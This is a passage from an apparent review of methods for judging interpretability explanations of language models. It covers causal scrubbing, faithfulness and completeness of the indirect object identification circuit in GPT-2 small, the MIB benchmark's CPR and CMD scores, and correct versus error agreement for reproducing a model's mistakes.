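On Redwood's scale, the constant guess would score 87%, because the baseline, which shuffles the model's answers, is very poor. The model is almost certain of its answers, so each mistake after shuffling is made with great confidence and has a loss of about 11. Redwood chose this baseline because the aim was to explain why the model makes the guesses it does.

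The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed model is right more often than the constant guess, but it is as confident as the original model, so its mistakes add a lot to its loss. The researchers expected adjusting its confidence to reduce the loss to well below 0.573. One reader replied that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

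The accuracy figures support the researchers' claim that the hypothesis captures something real. But a score of 72% does not mean the hypothesis explains 72% of the model's behaviour, and Redwood itself describes the percentage as "not very meaningful as a fraction". A few months after publication, one of the method's developers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. They suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

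In a later review, an author said the method's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to leave the field. The author also said there had been little follow-up, partly because the method makes explanations look bad. Another commenter agreed that explanations score poorly but pointed to several successful uses on very small models.

### Adding what the hypothesis left out

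Low scores for popular explanations suggest that causal scrubbing is a demanding test, but a false hypothesis can make a model look better than it is. In an example from Redwood's appendix, a model is asked to guess a bit that it can't predict, but it can decline and score 0. A guess gains 2 points or loses 1 in an easy round, and gains 10 or loses 20 in a hard one. The model's best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the two are equally common.

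Suppose we hypothesise that the model knows the right answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing replaces its output in a hard round with its output in a random round that should have the same answer. Half the time, this is an easy round in which the model happened to guess that answer, so the scrubbed model earns 10 points. The average rises to about 2.6. A mismatch this large would by itself count against the hypothesis, but a smaller overestimate could hide an omission elsewhere in the hypothesis that lowers the score.

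Redwood suspects that no efficient test can reject every false explanation. As a partial remedy, it proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. A replacement is then allowed only if both the original hypothesis and the addition allow it. If an addition considerably changes the predicted score, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the guessing game, the adversary could add that the model behaves differently in easy and hard rounds. Replacements could then no longer mix easy and hard rounds, and the average would return to 0.25. This adversary searches for missing details, unlike the one in parameter decomposition, which searches for damaging ablations.

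This test would miss some omissions. Adding the correct list of 383 exceptions to the account of the addition network would leave its error rate against the true sums at 3.0%, so the adversary would gain nothing by pointing them out. For the program whose answer is always 2 too high, the average error also stays at 2 however the adversary restricts the random replacements, because the increases and decreases balance within any group of equivalent inputs.

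A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* suggests a stronger adversary, which picks the single worst replacement that the hypothesis allows. Always replacing the last number with 1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and expose the false hypothesis. But in the toy model with one neuron, the same adversary could pick the largest interference every time, and the test would then reject a hypothesis that Redwood wants to accept. A test this strict would lose the tolerance for noise that was the reason for using the average loss.

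Redwood's own proposal also has an unsolved problem. Causal scrubbing lets researchers rewrite a model's computation in any form that gives the same outputs, as they did when they separated the interference from the squared terms. An adversary may need a different rewrite to show what the explanation leaves out. If the two rewrites divide the computation into incompatible steps, Redwood has no way to combine the hypotheses. The researchers call this "a pretty bad problem" because such rewriting seems very important in practice, and they report that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for a while without solving it.

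## Testing on the model's right and wrong answers separately

An average score can also hide mistakes because they are rare. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in fewer than 1% of indirect object identification sentences, so a circuit that corrected all these mistakes would have almost the same average score as the model. To find out whether a circuit reproduces the mistakes, researchers have to score it on them separately. Wang's circuit for this task is a good place to start because the task is one of the most studied in mechanistic interpretability.

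### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's ("Mary" minus "John" in the sentence about the store). F is the average logit difference over the sentences they generated, and for the whole model M it is 3.56. They judged their circuit C by three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.
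- Completeness: if researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the model, F should stay similar for the two, whichever of the circuit's heads they choose.
- Minimality: every head in the circuit should matter, at least once certain other heads are gone. Each one changed F by at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness is meant to catch duplicate mechanisms. Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful, but if researchers remove that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working but the model still works. When Wang's team ablated the main heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small, F fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over.

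These backups distort the results of methods that score components in isolation. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared when they disrupted a group of heads. The backup heads scored 0.74 and the main heads 0.14. When they also prevented other components from compensating, the backup heads scored 0.60 and the main heads 1.16.

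Wang's circuit did well on completeness when the team removed random sets of heads or whole functional groups. But the team also searched for sets whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, and found some that left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

### Heads that lower the right answer's score

Two of the circuit's 26 heads make the model less likely to give the right answer. Like the copying heads, they attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang's team replaced these heads' direct contributions with ones from sentences about unrelated people, the logit difference rose considerably. A search for the components that do the task best would therefore discard both heads, even though the model uses them.

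Faithfulness is no reason to keep the opposing heads and the backups either. Wang's team compared the full circuit with a simpler one without them. The simpler circuit had a |F(M) − F(C)| of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, and lower is better. It did worse on completeness for random sets and whole groups, but the two circuits had similarly large gaps in the search for the most revealing sets.

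A circuit that omits the opposing heads can avoid some of the model's mistakes. Suppose that on one sentence the copying heads add 5 to the logit difference and the opposing heads subtract 2. The logit difference is 3, so the model gives the right name, as would a circuit without the opposing heads. On another sentence, the copying heads add only 1 and the opposing heads subtract 2. The logit difference is −1, so the model gives the wrong name, but a circuit without the opposing heads gives the right one.

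### Performance and distance from the model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that improve performance on a task. Others wanted every component with a measurable effect, including those that make performance worse. The benchmark has a score for each goal, and both scores start from the same ratio:

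f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If f is 0, the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model. If f is 1, it matches the model's average, and if f is above 1, it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

A method for finding circuits can produce them at any size. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) are

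CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. In practice, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% and estimates the areas from these. A higher CPR is better, while the best possible CMD is 0.

Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 for the fully ablated model. One method keeps the heads that oppose the right answer, and its circuits have an m of 3.6 at every size below the full model. Another method drops those heads, and its circuits have an m of 6.

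| Method | m | f | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the opposing heads | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Drops the opposing heads | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The method that drops the heads does better on CPR, and the method that keeps them does better on CMD. Mueller and colleagues call the two goals "valid but complementary". They suggest using CPR to find the components that support a behaviour, and CMD to explain the full algorithm behind it, including unwanted behaviour.

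In practice, different methods lead on the two scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team had strong CMD scores, while another had the strongest CPR scores by combining several existing methods. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the combined method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. The same circuits can't have produced both scores, because if f averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. The circuits that do the task well therefore differ from those that resemble the model, even when the same method finds both.

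CMD is the better score for someone who wants to explain the model, but it still compares averages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 5 on one prompt and −1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Each averages 2, so f is 1 and the distance is 0, although the circuit is right on the second prompt and the model is wrong. Average loss has the same cancellation problem. The benchmark's other track, which tests where a model represents a particular concept, avoids this by discarding every example the model gets wrong. Mueller's team suggests that future versions could cover failures too.

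Researchers can avoid cancellation by comparing outputs one input at a time. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which a circuit diverges most from its model. They found that the indirect object circuit and another published circuit sometimes behaved very differently from the full model, even on ordinary inputs from the task. This approach finds a circuit's worst failures, but it doesn't single out the inputs on which the model is wrong.

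### Correct agreement and error agreement

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, sort the prompts by whether the full model answers them correctly. They give the model and the circuit the same list of candidate answers for each prompt, and count the candidate with the highest logit as the answer. They then calculate two scores:

correct agreement = P(the circuit gives the model's answer | the model is right),

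error agreement = P(the circuit gives the model's answer | the model is wrong).

Prompts are grouped by whether the model answers them correctly, but in both groups the circuit has to match the model's own answer. Error agreement requires the same wrong answer, so a circuit gets no credit for correcting the model or for making a different mistake. For the invented network, "it adds modulo 113" has a correct agreement of 100% and an error agreement of 0%, while its agreement over all pairs is 97%.

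On indirect object identification, the only candidates are the two names in the sentence. GPT-2 small chose the wrong one in 884 of 100,000 new sentences. Zhang's team scored circuits on all 884 of these and on 10,000 sentences that the model got right. They tested Wang's circuit and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes a connection if the model's output barely changes without it. EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns a switch for each connection. The results under mean ablation were as follows, with f calculated much as in the benchmark:

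| Circuit | Size | f | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256 to 268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two candidates, a coin toss would give an error agreement of 50%, so all four circuits do worse than chance at reproducing the model's mistakes. When Wang's circuit disagrees with the model on the sentences the model gets wrong, it gives the right name, so it corrects about 85% of the mistakes it is supposed to explain. This is not visible in f or in the circuit's overall agreement with the model, which is almost 99%.

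The result for the automated circuits is more surprising. The three methods searched for circuits that minimise the KL divergence from the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, without using the correct answers. The circuits were therefore meant to reproduce the model's mistakes too, but they did not reproduce most of them.

Circuits reproduce the model's wrong answers less well partly because those answers are rare. The model got only 135 of the 13,000 sentences that the team used to find these circuits wrong, so mistakes had little influence on the average divergence. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same gap appeared on multiple-choice science questions, where mistakes were common. Gemma-2 2B, a language model from Google, was wrong on 38.4% of the harder questions used to find its circuits, yet a circuit with 1% of its connections reproduced 80.3%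 of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The CMD for this task was 0.055, which looks very good, but CMD gives little weight to small circuits because it averages over all sizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that circuits with 1% to 2% of the components count no more than those with 50% to 51%, a size at which almost any method has recovered the behaviour.

The ablation method also affects the scores. With resample ablation, error agreement on the indirect object task rose to 17.6–51.4%, but correct agreement fell to 91.2–97.8%. With replacement values optimised to keep the circuit's output close to the model's, correct agreement was above 99% and error agreement was 8.1–44.0%. None of the twelve combinations of circuit and ablation came close to reproducing right and wrong answers equally well.

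### An exception

One circuit reproduced the model's errors slightly better than its right answers. The task was to continue a docstring, the description that programmers write inside a Python function. Given the function's list of arguments and an unfinished docstring that describes them in order, the model had to name the next argument. Zhang and colleagues used a small transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. It chose among 14 candidates and was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts.

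Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections gave the model's exact answer on 69.4% of these errors and on 65.6% of the prompts the model got right. The first figure is impressive because each prompt has 13 possible wrong answers, and it shows that existing methods can find circuits that reproduce errors. But the circuit also fails to reproduce about a third of the model's right answers, and its higher agreement on errors than on right answers depends on the ablation. With the optimised replacement values, its agreement rose to about 90% on right answers and fell to 60.0% on errors.

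The hand-built circuit for the same task shows why the gap between the two scores isn't enough by itself. Switching from mean to resample ablation shrank its gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, but mostly because its correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Its error agreement rose only slightly, from 35.8% to 38.9%.

### Restoring the missing errors

Zhang's team then looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that Wang's circuit would need to reproduce the model's mistakes. Wang's circuit includes each head only at certain positions in the sentence, such as the last word or the second mention of the repeated name. The team considered 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a position the circuit had left out. A search added the most promising ones step by step. It rewarded error agreement, penalised each addition, and heavily penalised any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point.

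The final extension had 63 additions, more than twice as many as the 26 heads in the original circuit. The team tested it on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong:

| | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's circuit | 99.34% | 14.22% |
| With the 63 additions | 98.93% | 75.11% |
| With a constant bias towards the repeated name | 98.93% | 20.44% |

Two controls make this more convincing. Any large addition to a circuit brings it closer to the full model, so the team also tried random extensions with a similar structure. Error agreement for these extensions ranged from 17.33% to 41.33%, with a median of 29.33%. Adding heads at random recovers some errors, but far fewer than adding the chosen heads. The second control, in the last row of the table, adds a constant to the repeated name's score, which makes the circuit give the wrong name more often without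 adding any mechanism. For the same drop in agreement on correct answers, it recovered only a few of the errors.

As with mean ablation, the additions raised agreement under resample ablation, from 40.89% to 60.89% on the model's wrong answers and from 91.41% to 97.67% on its right answers.

The extended circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's mistakes, but it no longer matches the model on 106 sentences that the model gets right. Those 106 are a small percentage of the model's right answers, but they offset most of the gain in total agreement. On a further 5,200 sentences, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point target set for the search. Making the circuit more than three times as large therefore adds almost nothing for someone who cares only about total agreement, though it helps a lot in studying why the model makes mistakes.

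### How the model comes to answer "Courtney"

One recovered mistake is on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", which Wang's circuit gives, but GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" higher. In Wang's account, earlier heads detect that "Courtney" occurs twice, and inhibition heads then send a signal that steers the copying heads away from her name.

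Zhang's team found that the signal also depends on the object, in this case the bone. The mistake arises in three steps:

1. Heads missing from Wang's circuit carry information from the object word, which changes what the inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney".
2. The altered signal makes the copying heads attend more to "Courtney".
3. The copying heads do their usual job of copying the name they attend to, which is now the wrong one.

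The team tested this on all 137 recovered mistakes. They inserted only the altered inhibition signal into Wang's circuit, which then gave the model's wrong name on 120 of them. They also replaced the information about the object in the extended circuit with that from a sentence identical except for the word "snack", which restored the right name on 107 of the 137. When they repeated the replacement but held the inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The inhibition heads therefore carry much but not all of the object's influence.

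A second route to the error passes through the right name. In a sentence where the right answer is "Katie" and the model answers "Vanessa", five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents "Katie". A copying head then retrieves "Katie" less strongly and an opposing head retrieves it more strongly, and both changes favour "Vanessa". Restoring only this effect in Wang's circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. A circuit chosen for performance would have left out the opposing heads, so it could not have shown how they contributed to the error.

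The three-step algorithm for this task doesn't mention the object, so it gives no reason to expect any of this. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* also found that the object matters a great deal. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of sentences in which someone gives "the keys", but on only 7.5% of sentences with one of seven other objects. That study counted any answer other than the right name as a failure, so the model did not necessarily prefer the repeated name in these cases. The most obvious internal explanation was a feature associated with cryptographic keys, which was highly active on the failures, but deleting it left the model's accuracy on those sentences as poor as before. Neither study identifies which property of the object word causes the failures.

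### How much a low score means

Some errors may be hard to reproduce only because the model's top two candidates have nearly the same logit, so a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse their order. To check this, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a right answer that had a similar gap between the top two logits.

Matching made little difference for Wang's circuit under mean ablation, which still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct sentences and 14.8% of the errors. For the EAP-IG circuit, the gap narrowed from 57.4 to 39.5 points. On the harder science questions, the gap could disappear. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of the matched ones and 54.9% of the errors. That circuit was poor at reproducing close decisions, whether the model was right or wrong.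 But Gemma-2 2B's circuits for the easier science questions still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching.

Giving errors more weight in the search for a circuit is an obvious remedy, but it reduces agreement on the model's right answers. When Zhang's team made errors count for half of the total KL divergence, the error agreement of ACDC circuits on the indirect object task rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because the model is right on more than 99% of sentences, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more of the model's mistakes in 100,000 sentences, but about 7,600 fewer of its right answers.

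Higher error agreement also doesn't prove that researchers have found the cause of the errors. With only two candidates, raising the wrong name's logit by a constant turns some close decisions into mistakes, and some of these will match the model's. In one experiment, the team filled the ablated parts of circuits with activations from sentences the model gets wrong. This reproduced more errors, but a constant shift reproduced at least as many while lowering agreement on correct answers about as much. The 63 additions are better evidence because they recovered far more errors than a shift and the team traced some of those errors through particular heads.

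The study doesn't show that these errors are memorised training examples. The team built the sentences from templates with randomly chosen names and did not check whether the sentences appeared in the models' training data. The influence of the object word suggests a side effect of the model's general language processing rather than recall of a taught answer. The results are therefore evidence that circuits omit causes of a model's mistakes, but not that they omit what the model memorised.

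Error agreement would also be a poor test of many memorised answers. If a language model recalls that Tirana is the capital of Albania, the answer is right, so the prompt counts towards correct agreement. Researchers would need a separate group of prompts to test memorised facts or recited passages.

More than one circuit may score well on both kinds of agreement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models. Circuits from the same model could have quite different connections and still perform the same computation, so the researchers caution against treating any single circuit as the model's unique mechanism. They also found that a test can overstate a circuit's accuracy, by as much as 85 percentage points, if it keeps every outgoing connection of the circuit's components instead of only the connections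 selected.

### How to report the results

Zhang and colleagues hold that a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour must reproduce the model's exact errors, but that this alone is not enough. The first five steps below follow their recommendations, and the last two adapt controls from their experiments.

1. Run the full model on every prompt, using a fixed list of candidate answers and a fixed rule for ties. Sort the prompts into those it gets right and those it gets wrong, and use the same two groups for every circuit, size and ablation.
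2. State which data the test uses, how many prompts are in each group, how large the circuit is and how the ablation works. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the positions in the text, and whether researchers ablate components or connections. If the model makes no errors, error agreement is undefined. If it makes only a few, the estimate is too uncertain to be useful, and Zhang's team left out two tasks with five and seven errors for this reason.
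3. Report correct agreement, error agreement and the difference between them. Count an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer.
4. If there are more than two candidates, also report how often the circuit is wrong in any way on the model's errors. For example, if it gives the same wrong answer on 50% of them and a different wrong answer on 20%, it corrects the remaining 30%.
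5. Repeat the test for a range of circuit sizes chosen in advance, and plot the two kinds of agreement separately. A narrowing gap may mean that the circuit reproduces more errors, or only that it reproduces fewer right answers.
6. Compare errors with right answers on which the model was about equally confident.
7. If a change to the circuit raises error agreement, check whether a constant shift in the logits or a random addition of the same size would have done as well.
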